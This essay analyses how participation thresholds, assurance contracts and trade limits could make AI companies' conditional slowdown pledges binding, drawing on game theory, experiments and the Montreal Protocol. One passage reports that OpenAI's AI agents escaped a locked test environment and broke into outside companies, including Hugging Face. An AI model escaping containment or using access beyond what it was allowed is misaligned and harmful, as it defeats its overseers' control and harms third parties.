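# Participation thresholds and assurance contracts as conditions for AI restraint

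## Why promises to slow down "if others do" can wait indefinitely

Participation thresholds and assurance contracts turn many separate promises into a single commitment that starts for everyone at once. The parties agree in advance to do something burdensome, but none of them has to act until enough have agreed. States have written such clauses into treaties for decades, and some fundraisers use the same principle when they return donors' money if a campaign falls short. The idea matters for artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") systems repeatedly said in 2026 that development should slow down, but that none of them could do much about it alone. A conditional pledge is a promise to act only if named others act too. Two companies can each make such a pledge in good faith and keep it, yet go on racing because each is waiting for the other.

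### What the companies and their staff promised in 2026

In July 2026 employees of the main AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,386 signatures by September. The signers included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to control the systems, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. No signer committed to slowing anything. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters his company had helped shape the wording. Anthropic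 endorsed the text as a company, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The two direct rivals therefore backed the same account of the problem, but the statement contained no offer from either company to slow down if the other did.

Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies keep training new models but take enough time to align them (to make them reliably do what their developers intend) and to safeguard them, with outsiders confirming the result. He set out three steps:

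1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This needs the whole industry and, because antitrust law stands in the way of some of it, government support.
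3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026): a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses would be the most feasible, shared testing before release harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that build their own successors harder still.

The first step, the only one Anthropic took alone, lets outsiders see whether a company is keeping its promises, but it doesn't slow anyone down. The slowing comes in the second and third steps, and Amodei linked those two as well. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quoted him as writing that democracies can safely slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of their rivals in authoritarian states, above all China. So Anthropic's slowdown depends on its American rivals, and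 how much American companies can slow down together depends on how far behind the Chinese developers are. Berkowitz added that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

The other company leaders replied the same day. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). This is an opinion with no promise, so it has no condition. Altman agreed in a post that "we need to pace the frontier" and said of the embedded evaluators that "we will do the same" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct and the details needed working through.

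Two days later Altman was more definite. He wrote that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that the company now writes "explicit safety cases", meaning reasoned arguments that a system is safe enough, before any training run that it expects to "significantly increase capability". This was the closest any of the leaders came that week to an unconditional promise about development itself. But a promise to justify each training run with a safety case does not set how quickly one run follows another.

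The plainest conditional pledge of the year came before all of these. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, described systems that would let developers check whether others had slowed down. If such systems existed, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. "We expect" is more a forecast than a commitment, and the pledge does not name the other developers. Favaro and Clark noted that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but their pledge specifies none of these. By November the offer had become less clear. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the whole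 industry, but he also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The offer to slow down still stood, but it is unclear whether the offer to pause did.

### Two sincere pledges and no slowdown

Suppose, generously, that everyone meant what they said. Two companies, A and B, each choose between slowing down and racing. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means a better result for that company.

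| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both companies like the joint slowdown best. Neither would cheat on it, because a company gets 4 if both slow down and 3 if it races while the other slows. Each fears the 0 it would get by slowing while the other races.

Now A and B each pledge to slow down once the other verifiably has, and not before. Both are racing when they make the pledge, so neither is obliged to slow down, and the same is true the next day. Neither has lied or broken a promise. Let *a* = 1 if A slows and 0 if it races, and define *b* likewise for B. Both pledges then amount to *a* = *b*, which holds if both slow or both race. The pledges rule out one slowing while the other races, but they don't determine which of the other two outcomes occurs, so the industry,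 which starts out racing, keeps racing.

Whether A does better by going first depends on the probability *p* it assigns to B slowing down too. Slowing gives A an average payoff of 4*p*, and racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so slowing is better on average only if *p* is above two thirds. That threshold assumes a fairly mild penalty for slowing alone, a payoff of 0. Favaro and Clark warned that a slowdown which lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". If A shares that worry and puts the payoff from slowing alone at −4, the threshold rises to six sevenths, even though A values the joint slowdown as much as before.

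Public statements might raise *p*. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the July text because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary. But such statements are weak evidence of intent, because even a company that fully intends to race does better if its rival slows (3 instead of 2), so it has reason to say the same thing. Critics raised this problem. In Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself asks rivals to slow down*, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, said that Anthropic wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take". In September, David Sacks, a former technology adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government.

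Sacks's dare is a poor test of sincerity. Given the numbers in the table, a company that sincerely wants a joint slowdown would still decline to slow down alone unless it were fairly confident that its rivals would follow. A fairer test would be to offer the company a binding agreement that takes effect only if its rivals also sign. If the company does not want a slowdown, as Marcus suspects, it would have to refuse to sign or risk being bound to slow down.

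### When starting together is enough

If the table's payoff for racing while the other company slows rises from 3 to 5, because the lead is worth more than the lost safety, A prefers to race whether B slows (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0). The same is true of B, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 4 by slowing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side prefers to race whatever the other does. The original table is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if it is sure the other will also hold back. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag if they all keep their posts but are tempted to run after a hare.

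A guarantee that both companies start on the same day solves the stag hunt. If the agreement takes effect only when both have signed, A gets 4 by signing if B also signs, and stays at 2 if B does not. A no longer needs to be two-thirds sure that B will slow down, because it no longer risks getting 0 by slowing down alone. Once the slowdown has begun, neither company gains by leaving it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same guarantee would get both companies to sign, but each would then have a reason to resume development in secret. The agreement would therefore also need enforcement. A company gains 1 by cheating (5 minus 4), so the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed 1. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must exceed 2.

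Quick detection can help deter cheating even without a penalty. Suppose A cheats, and B notices after a fraction *f* of the period and goes back to racing. A then gets 5 for that fraction and 2 for the rest, or 2 + 3*f* in all, which is less than 4 whenever *f* is below two thirds. Fast enough checking thus turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But this assumes that A loses the lead it gained by cheating when B resumes, and in AI it may not. Favaro and Clark expect that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead", and they note that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

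AI companies may be in either a prisoner's dilemma, which is the usual description, or a stag hunt. Axios called their situation a "classic" prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer slowing together while anyone who slows alone risks defeat, but both conditions also hold in a stag hunt. The games differ in whether a company would slow down if it were certain its rivals would too, and the evidence on that is thin and mixed. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites an analysis by the philosopher Amanda Askell and others in which each developer believes it is in its interest "to defect rather than cooperate". Anthropic's June pledge describes a company with stag-hunt preferences, yet the same essay calls the incentive to defect secretly "enormous".

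In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident the others would follow. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them in the time gained. If the companies saw it that way, they did not value a joint slowdown, and no assurance about rivals would have persuaded them to pause.

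By 2026 at least some AI companies placed more value on slowing down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a remark published in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". The size of the slowdown probably matters as much as this change in attitude. Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. If so, a company would gain little by breaking an agreement to slow down modestly, and the companies may well be in a stag hunt. A company would gain much more by breaking an agreement to halt completely, which looks more like the prisoner's dilemma.

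### Conditions on rivals and conditions on models

If-then commitments are conditional promises that cannot get stuck in this way. The developer promises that if a model turns out to have a specified dangerous capability, it will hold the model back until certain safeguards are in place. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contain promises of this kind, though Altman conceded in September that such tools had dealt mainly with the release of finished models and had missed what happens during development. The condition concerns the company's own model, and the company can test for it without anyone's cooperation, so two such commitments cannot wait on each other. If capabilities keep growing, the condition will sooner or later be met. If-then commitments are also easier to sign, because nobody has to stop anything when they sign.

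OpenAI behaved somewhat like this in the summer of 2026. Its AI agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, including the software platform Hugging Face. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, which it did without waiting for a rival to pause first. The pause covered only parts of the company's frontier work, according to Axios, and OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September.

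Competition becomes a problem again, however, once an if-then commitment takes effect. A company that stops because its own model failed a test loses ground to rivals whose models passed, or who never ran the test. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, whose proposal Felstead summarises, try to address this by combining the two sorts of condition. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes after the danger has been investigated and the defined safety thresholds have been met. The first pause depends on a test result, but all the later ones depend on what another company has done, so for those the developers again need some assurance about each other.

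Three devices could replace the separate waiting pledges with one commitment and one trigger, the observable event that turns a conditional pledge into a duty. Treaties use a participation threshold: states sign, then ratify (formally consent to be bound), and the treaty enters into force, binding those that have ratified, only when a required number or share of parties has done so. An assurance contract binds its signers, who may be companies or private persons, only if enough others sign, and otherwise releases them. A proposal specific to AI would base the threshold on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, instead of the number of participants. Restraint would begin once the developers who had joined held a set share of the world's compute, which is often measured in equivalents of one standard chip.

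## How a participation threshold changes the decision to join

When only two companies are involved, a joint slowdown needs both of them. A larger group can often manage without any one member, and each member knows this, so it may be tempted to let the others slow down without it. A participation threshold therefore has to address this temptation as well as the fear of going first.

Suppose ten identical parties each choose between restraint and racing. A party that holds back loses 4.5 and gives every party, itself included, a benefit of 1. (These numbers are invented too.) If *s* parties hold back, each of them gets *s* − 4.5, and each party that races gets *s*. All ten would be better off holding back together, because each would get 5.5 instead of 0. But however many others hold back, a party that joins them ends up 3.5 worse off than if it had raced, because it loses 4.5 and gets back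 only 1. Without a threshold, nobody joins, because each party would rather be a free rider, benefiting from the others' restraint while it races.

### The pivotal signature

Suppose the ten parties draft a treaty that binds its members only once *k* parties have joined. If *k* − 1 have already joined, the next party to decide is pivotal, because its decision determines whether the treaty takes effect. It gets *k* − 4.5 by joining and 0 by staying out, so it does better by joining whenever *k* is 5 or more.

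For any such threshold, exactly *k* parties joining is an equilibrium, meaning that no party could do better by changing its own choice alone. If a member left, the treaty would no longer be in force. An outsider that joined would give up 4.5 to add 1 to a benefit it already gets. But nobody joining is also an equilibrium, because one signature would not bring the treaty into force, so the threshold makes joint restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

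Signing carries no risk when the threshold is ten, just as in the two-company agreement, but a party can regret signing when the threshold is lower. Suppose the threshold is seven and all ten parties decide at the same moment, without consulting each other. If a party thinks each of the others is more than about 55 per cent likely to sign, it is better off staying out, because the risk of joining a treaty that would have started anyway outweighs the chance that its signature will be the one needed to reach seven. If all ten sign with exactly that probability, the treaty reaches seven signatures only about 27 per cent of the time.

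### Why the other nine would go ahead

So on paper, a threshold of ten gives the highest total payoff, removes the risk from signing and leaves no room for free riders. If one party refuses, the other nine should go back to racing under the treaty's terms and get 0, but they could instead sign a new treaty among themselves and get 4.5 each. A party that foresees this can expect 9 from staying out, instead of 5.5 from joining.

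Treaties of nine and of eight have the same weakness. The last column of this table shows what each remaining member would get if one member left and the rest carried on.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Remaining members get if one leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | no outsiders | 4.5 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 9 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 7 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 0.5 |
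| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | −0.5 |

The unravelling stops at five parties. If one of the five left, the other four would lose by continuing their restraint, so they really would give up, and the party that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. Five is the only threshold that survives renegotiation, but it produces a poor outcome. The ten parties get 27.5 in total, half of what full restraint would have brought, and 25 of that goes to the five outsiders.

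The economist Scott Barrett worked out the general version of this argument in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). He assumed that states can stay out of any treaty and that their diplomats, who can meet and rewrite the terms at any time, will not pass up a deal that benefits all of them. The size of the smallest coalition that can hold together is then the first whole number above the cost of restraint divided by its benefit. Here that is 4.5 divided by 1, so the coalition has five members. Everyone joins only if the others would gain nothing by going ahead without one member. For ten parties, that requires a cost of at least 9, so each party gains at most 1 from the complete deal.

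A large group can sometimes sustain full cooperation when a small one cannot. In one of Barrett's examples, 150 countries can all cooperate because each country's restraint costs it 149 and gives every country 1, but each gains only 1 overall. In another, restraint costs a country 4 and gives every country 3. Five countries would get 11 each if all of them joined, but only two join and get 2 each, while the other three get 6 each. Barrett concluded that self-enforcing treaties achieve least where cooperation is most needed.

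States deal with each other year after year, and in standard game theory a threat to race forever if anyone defects can sustain cooperation among any number of sufficiently patient players. Barrett argued that this threat isn't credible either, because after a defection everyone would rather start cooperating again. He therefore looked at a milder punishment, in which the defector makes amends by holding back for a round while all the others race. In the ten-party example, the nine punishers would each get 1 in that round, from the defector's restraint, but 5.5 if they forgave the defector. They would therefore forgive, and a party that knows this has little reason to fear punishment if it defects.

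Barrett also tested the assumption that every state keeps its treaty promises. With costs and benefits like those above, the number of states that would join did not change. The worst a member can do by cheating is to behave as if it had never signed, so a treaty that can deter states from staying out can also deter cheating. "The constraint on international cooperation is free-rider deterrence, not compliance enforcement," he wrote. This argument assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does, which is a much safer assumption about treaty membership than about training runs, so AI developers would have to worry about both free-riding and cheating.

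Barrett limited his theory to states, and noted that firms can sign a contract that courts will enforce if the law allows them to cooperate. Such a contract would help prevent cheating by AI companies that had signed it. But if one of ten companies refused to sign, a court would have no reason to stop the other nine from signing a new contract without it, so each company would still be tempted to refuse.

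### Does anyone believe the threshold?

Earlier theorists had reached different conclusions about large groups. Black, Levi and de Meza (1993), in *Creating a good atmosphere*, studied how many ratifications a climate treaty should require. They found that the best number was fairly robust to changes in circumstances, and that having many countries might even improve a treaty's prospects. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that agreements could achieve little when many countries share a resource. The difference probably depends largely on whether countries would stand by a threshold after missing it. If they would, each signature might decide whether the treaty takes effect, so a high threshold can bring in a large group. If they would negotiate a smaller deal instead, a high threshold isn't credible.

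In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) let countries choose the threshold as part of the game. In their model, some but not all of the countries form a treaty, and the threshold sustains it. This may explain why states that know they will be tempted to free-ride still write minimum participation clauses, because the clause limits every state's temptation, including their own. The clause works only if the countries don't change the threshold after choosing it.

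In these models exactly the required number of parties joins, whereas most actual treaties end up with more members than the clause required. Barrett took this as a sign that the clause usually helps to coordinate states that would be content to join if enough others did, as in a stag hunt, and less often deters free riders. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), on the ratification of multilateral treaties, likewise presents the clause as a response to uncertainty about whether other states are willing to cooperate. Finus (2004) pointed out in *Modesty pays* that the standard model also cannot explain treaties that nearly everyone joined, such as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, unless something is added to it. The possible additions he lists include a minimum participation clause, payments between countries and links to other issues.

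Assuming that the parties are identical is another simplification. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2009) extended the analysis to unequal countries that choose their own threshold. There is some evidence that such countries want different thresholds. *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016), a survey of climate negotiators, found that small countries with little bargaining power tended to prefer large membership requirements. This makes sense if they fear being bound by a treaty that more powerful countries can ignore.

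### What people do in the laboratory

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) tested whether people would go ahead without someone who refused. The experiment put 88 people into groups of four for 20 rounds and gave each person 20 points per round to keep or contribute to a common pot. In one version, every point in the pot returned 0.4 points to each of the four players, so contributing helped the group but left the contributor worse off. Before each round, the players said whether they were willing to commit to contributing all their points. The willing players then learned how many of them there were, and the commitment took effect only if they all agreed to it.

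If three willing players agreed, they would get about 23.3 points each after a small charge for running the arrangement, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. The fourth player would get 44. Players who cared only about their own points should have accepted this, just as the nine parties in the example should go ahead without the tenth. But groups with exactly three willing players went ahead only 23 per cent of the time. Groups in which all four were willing did so 69 per cent of the time, and 94 per cent of the time in the last five rounds. Of all the agreements that formed, 83 per cent included everybody.

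Kosfeld and colleagues explain the refusals by a dislike of earning less than others. In their model, a player averages how far the other three are ahead of him, multiplies that by a number measuring how much he minds, and subtracts the result from his own points. In the three-player deal, only the outsider is ahead, by about 20.7 points, so the average is 6.9. The deal gave each member 3.3 points more than no deal, so anyone whose number is above 0.48 would turn it down. Because the same four people stayed together throughout, some may also have rejected a deal in one round to get the holdout to join in the next.

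Whatever the motive, people carried out a threat that should be empty according to the renegotiation argument. The option to form such agreements also raised average contributions from 5.0 points to 10.6. But players were less willing to refuse a partial deal when it was worth more. In a second version, each point returned 0.65, a three-player deal was worth about 38 points to its members, and trios went ahead 37 per cent of the time. A government or company with far more at stake might be less willing to give up a good partial deal out of a sense of fairness.

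Other experimenters let the players choose the threshold. In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) had groups of six vote on how many members an agreement would need, then decide publicly, one by one, whether to join. When everyone's contribution was useful, the groups set the threshold at six in 86 of 120 rounds, and all six players joined in 82 of those. Players could not lower the threshold after someone refused, so the experiment does not show whether groups would have kept it if they could.

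The results were much worse when only the first three contributions were of any use, so that the sensible arrangement was for three players to contribute and three to free-ride. Groups chose a threshold of three in 59 rounds, but the agreement formed in only 28 of them. In most of the failures, a player whose signature was still needed refused to sign, even though joining would have earned that player more than letting the agreement fail. In 18 cases, the player who blocked the agreement had voted for the threshold of three. McEvoy and colleagues think such players hoped to be among the free riders and preferred no agreement to being among the contributors. In 22 other rounds, groups had all six players contribute, which wasted half of the contributions but left no free riders.

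Refusing early and visibly can be a tactic for making others join. McEvoy's *Not It* reports an experiment in which players in groups of ten had a minute to join an agreement or opt out for good, while a screen showed what the others had decided. In theory, the first players to decide should opt out at once, so that the agreement needs everyone who remains and they have no choice but to join. When the threshold was three, most of the early deciders joined instead, and an agreement formed in 96 per cent of rounds. When it was six, at least half of the players in each of the first four positions to decide opted out, and an agreement formed in only 62 per cent of rounds.

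When McEvoy raised the threshold, he also raised the cost of contributing from 7 to about 15, which more than doubled the advantage of staying out. He could not say whether the groups failed because six signatures are harder to collect than three or because some players preferred to block the agreement rather than let others profit from it. In 41 per cent of the agreements that the high-threshold groups did form, the outcome depended on the last person to decide.

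### When outsiders do harm

In all of these models and experiments, an outsider only fails to help, but in a race it also gets ahead. To include this in the ten-party example, suppose that each outsider reduces every member's payoff by *d*, because members fall behind it while they hold back. With *s* members, each member then gets *s* − 4.5 − *d*(10 − *s*). This illustration does not come from Barrett or the other theorists.

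| Cost of each outsider to each member (*d*) | Smallest worthwhile coalition | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 8 | 1.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.5 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.5 | no outsiders |

The smallest coalition worth having grows as rivalry increases. When *d* is 5, it must include all ten parties. If one refuses, the other nine would each get 9 − 4.5 − 5, or −0.5, by going ahead, so they return to racing. The refuser then gets 0 instead of the 5.5 it could have had by signing. The threat to abandon the deal is now credible, so a party that hoped to free-ride does better to sign. This happens once *d* exceeds 4.5, which is what each of the nine would gain from going ahead if the outsider did them no harm.

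The fear of being overtaken keeps an AI developer from slowing down alone, but it also makes it believable that the developer would leave an incomplete agreement. The threshold therefore does not have to rely on the sense of fairness that Kosfeld and colleagues observed. In this respect, a high threshold may suit an AI race better than climate policy, since a country that cuts its emissions still gets some benefit while others pollute.

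How large *d* is for AI depends on who stays out and on how much the members have agreed to give up. Favaro and Clark's warning about letting the least cautious developers catch up implies that *d* is large. Amodei's position suggests that *d* depends on the size of the slowdown. If democracies can safely slow down by as much as they are ahead, a Chinese developer outside the agreement does its members little harm until they have used up that lead, and a great deal afterwards. On that view, a complete halt would need China's participation from the first day. American companies could start a modest slowdown without China, though they would still have to watch for free riders among themselves.

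### A party that would rather race

So far every party has preferred the full agreement to an open race, even if it would have liked free riding more. Suppose instead that one of the ten expects to win the race and values it at 6. The agreement offers it only 5.5, so it refuses. The others' threat to go back to racing has no effect on this party, because it wants to race. If *d* is 5, the other nine cannot profitably go ahead, and the threshold of ten lets the one party that opposes the deal veto it. If *d* is 0.5, the nine can proceed without it and get 4 each.

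Rivalry therefore helps in dealing with a free rider but makes it harder to deal with a party that wants no agreement. The two are hard to tell apart beforehand, because both decline to sign and can claim they would rather race.

Payment might win over a reluctant party. In the example, the refuser needs only a little more than 0.5, and the other nine together gain 49.5 from a complete deal. But if the refuser values winning the race at more than 55, the nine could hand over everything they gain and still not persuade it. A company or government that expects lasting dominance from being first might well value it that highly. Payments also encourage bluffing, because a party that would have signed anyway can hold out for compensation. And each of the nine would like the other eight to pay. *Supporting Environmental Agreements under Asymmetry and Minimum Participation Rule* (Li, Fujita and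 Zhang, 2024) models transfers between unequal countries and applies a participation threshold here too, to the number of "supporters".

The other remedy is to lower *d*, for instance through penalties on outsiders, until going ahead is worthwhile for the willing parties. Or they can be more selective about whom the threshold must include, because developers differ. One outsider at the frontier could make restraint pointless for everyone else, while a dozen stragglers might make no difference. A threshold of ten out of ten gives every straggler a veto. A better threshold would require the parties whose absence would make the rest give up, and as few others as possible, since each required party can block the agreement by refusing to sign.

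## Thresholds that were met: Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, while the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 deal with greenhouse gases. Each treaty could take effect only after a minimum number of countries had joined and those countries accounted for a minimum share of consumption or emissions. Because both conditions applied, neither a few large countries nor many small ones could bring a treaty into effect by themselves. Montreal reached its threshold in 15 months and Paris in less than ten, but Kyoto took almost seven years.

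### Montreal: arguing over who could block the treaty

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foam and spray cans, and to clean electronics, because the chemicals were cheap, stable and non-toxic. CFCs are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere, where they break down the ozone that absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol froze industrialised countries' consumption of CFCs (production plus imports minus exports) at the 1986 level, then required cuts of 20 per cent by mid-1994 and 50 per cent by mid-1999.

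*Article 16* of the Montreal Protocol, as published by the United Nations Environment Programme, combined a threshold with a date. The treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations, representing at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986, had ratified it. If these conditions were not met by then, it would take effect 90 days after they were. A ratification by the European Economic Community did not count in addition to those of its members, so the same consumption could not be counted twice.

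The two-thirds threshold fell between two earlier proposals. UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), the text that delegates took to Montreal, would have required nine ratifications and 60 per cent of 1986 production. Both numbers were in square brackets because nobody had yet agreed to them. Under that draft, countries could have blocked the treaty only if they together accounted for more than 40 per cent of production.

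The White House wanted a higher threshold for the Montreal Protocol than the negotiators did. National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified papers, includes Reagan's instruction that the treaty should take effect only when a majority of the major producing and consuming countries had ratified it. A staff memo from the same week urged the negotiators to aim "well above the 50%" they had in mind. The week before the signing, the United States proposed letting any country with at least a tenth of world production block the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty*, this would have given both Japan and the Soviet Union a veto. American officials said they wanted to protect their industry from competitors in countries outside the treaty. One official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) called the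 veto more symbolic than real, since the United States expected every major country to join.

The Soviet Union supported the proposal, but Canada, France, Australia, New Zealand and several Scandinavian countries opposed it. Tom Clarkson, who led New Zealand's delegation, compared it to "basing votes at the International Whaling Commission on the size of your catch". His complaint applies to any threshold based on shares of a harmful activity, because such a threshold gives the heaviest users the most power over whether restraint begins. The usual defence is that restraint without the heaviest users would achieve little.

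The American proposal was also risky for American industry. The State Department had warned that if the talks failed, the courts would probably make the EPA regulate American companies anyway. A veto for Japan or the Soviet Union could therefore have left those companies under domestic limits while their competitors had none. Some officials may not have minded if the treaty stalled. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalled that opponents inside the administration tried late in the talks to reverse the American position and have him dismissed. But in its memo, the White House simply asked for as many major producers and consumers as possible, as a sincere supporter worried about free riders would also have done.

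### Who completed the Montreal threshold

Because the threshold was a share of world consumption, it required a world total. The lawyers who prepared the July draft had warned that world consumption figures might never exist, because countries outside the treaty would have no duty to supply them. According to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Director* (1989), seventy countries and the European Community reported their figures, and UNEP estimated the rest. It sent each missing country its estimate in May or June 1988 and announced that the estimate would stand unless the country objected by 30 August. The total came to about 1.14 million tonnes. This procedure prevented any country from delaying the treaty by withholding its figures. The same precaution would matter even more for a threshold based on AI companies' computing power.

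Mexico ratified first, in March 1988, and the United States followed in April. By the autumn the treaty had the required eleven countries but was still short of two-thirds of consumption, even after Japan and the Soviet Union had ratified. On 16 December eight European countries and the Community ratified together. The Los Angeles Times' *Europeans OK Pact to Limit Ozone-Destroying Chemicals* reported that this took the ratifiers' share of consumption "well above two-thirds", 16 days before the target date. By the end of the month 29 countries and the Community, with 83 per cent of world consumption, had joined, 13 of them in the last 16 days of the year.

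So the pivotal parties were the Europeans, whom Benedick remembered as the main opponents of controls. He recalled that company executives often sat on the official delegations, and that his team once found a Community negotiating instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French chemical company. The Europeans changed their position partly because the evidence improved. When the delegates signed in September 1987, most scientists still thought the ozone hole over Antarctica might be an anomaly. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also thinned over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan, and that CFCs were responsible. Countries also had commercial reasons to join the treaty.

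### Why staying out of Montreal did not pay

After the signing, the State Department warned American embassies in a cable about "pollution havens", countries outside the treaty that would expand production as its members cut back. The negotiators had tried to prevent this by limiting trade with non-members. Under the July draft, members would stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty's start, and products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, within about four years. They would also study whether to restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them, mainly electronics.

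Robert Reinstein, who negotiated this article for the United States, explained its purpose to ADST, an association that records diplomats' oral histories. The early substitutes for CFCs cost more and worked slightly less well, so a Korean company that kept using CFCs could have undercut American refrigerator makers in their own market. The trade limits were meant to show countries like Korea that they would not profit from staying out. To comply with world trade rules, the negotiators exempted any country outside the treaty that could show it was taking equivalent measures. Reinstein remembered only Colombia using the exemption. He said, "Everybody joined in the end, and we never had to impose restrictions."

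A ban like this works better when more countries apply it. In the ten-party example from the previous section, a party that joins is always 3.5 worse off than if it had stayed out. If members refuse to trade with outsiders, and an outsider loses 0.5 for each member it can't trade with, then a party facing four members loses 2 by staying out. That is less than 3.5, so it still stays out. A party facing nine members would lose 4.5, so it joins. The two losses are equal at seven members, and joining is the better choice when there are more than seven.

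With a threshold of eight, the treaty and its ban would start above that point, and the remaining two parties would then want to join as well. The ban also removes the weakness that Barrett found in high thresholds. If nine parties carry on without the tenth, the tenth still gets 9 from their restraint but loses 4.5 in trade, which leaves it with 4.5 instead of the 5.5 it would have had by joining. This example ignores members' own losses from the ban, but it shows why trade limits and a participation threshold work well together. The trade limits penalize staying out once most trading partners have joined, and the threshold ensures that most have joined before anyone has to cut anything.

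Montreal also required less sacrifice than its critics feared. In May 1987 Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, which had started out sceptical, estimated that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 990,000 deaths in the United States. It put the benefits at roughly 100 times the costs. At that ratio, the United States would have gained from cutting its own consumption even if those cuts produced only a small part of the benefit. It was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, at least on its government's figures.

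The prospect of substitutes divided the chemical companies. DuPont was already working on them, but Britain's ICI had none yet, and Reinstein thought the quarrel between American and European officials was partly a contest between the two companies. The American industry association accepted international controls in September 1986, before the formal talks opened. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for CFC substitutes in Washington. AT&T and a small Florida company developed a circuit-board cleaner from citrus fruit. Benedick concluded that the treaty had made research profitable by assuring companies that the CFC market would shrink, and that solutions came sooner and cost less than anyone had predicted.

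Economists have studied whether free-riding affected who ratified Montreal and when. *Why Cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) used a statistical model in which one country's decision could depend on another's, and rejected free-riding as a reason for not ratifying. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) used ratification dates to estimate how strongly governments influenced each other. In its model, each government decides in every period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership grows with time. The treaty forms sooner if one country's ratification makes joining more attractive to the rest, as it should have under the trade limits, and later if it makes free-riding more attractive. The 2003 finding makes delay from free-riding less likely for Montreal, but it cannot separate the effect of the trade limits from the effect of cheap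 substitutes.

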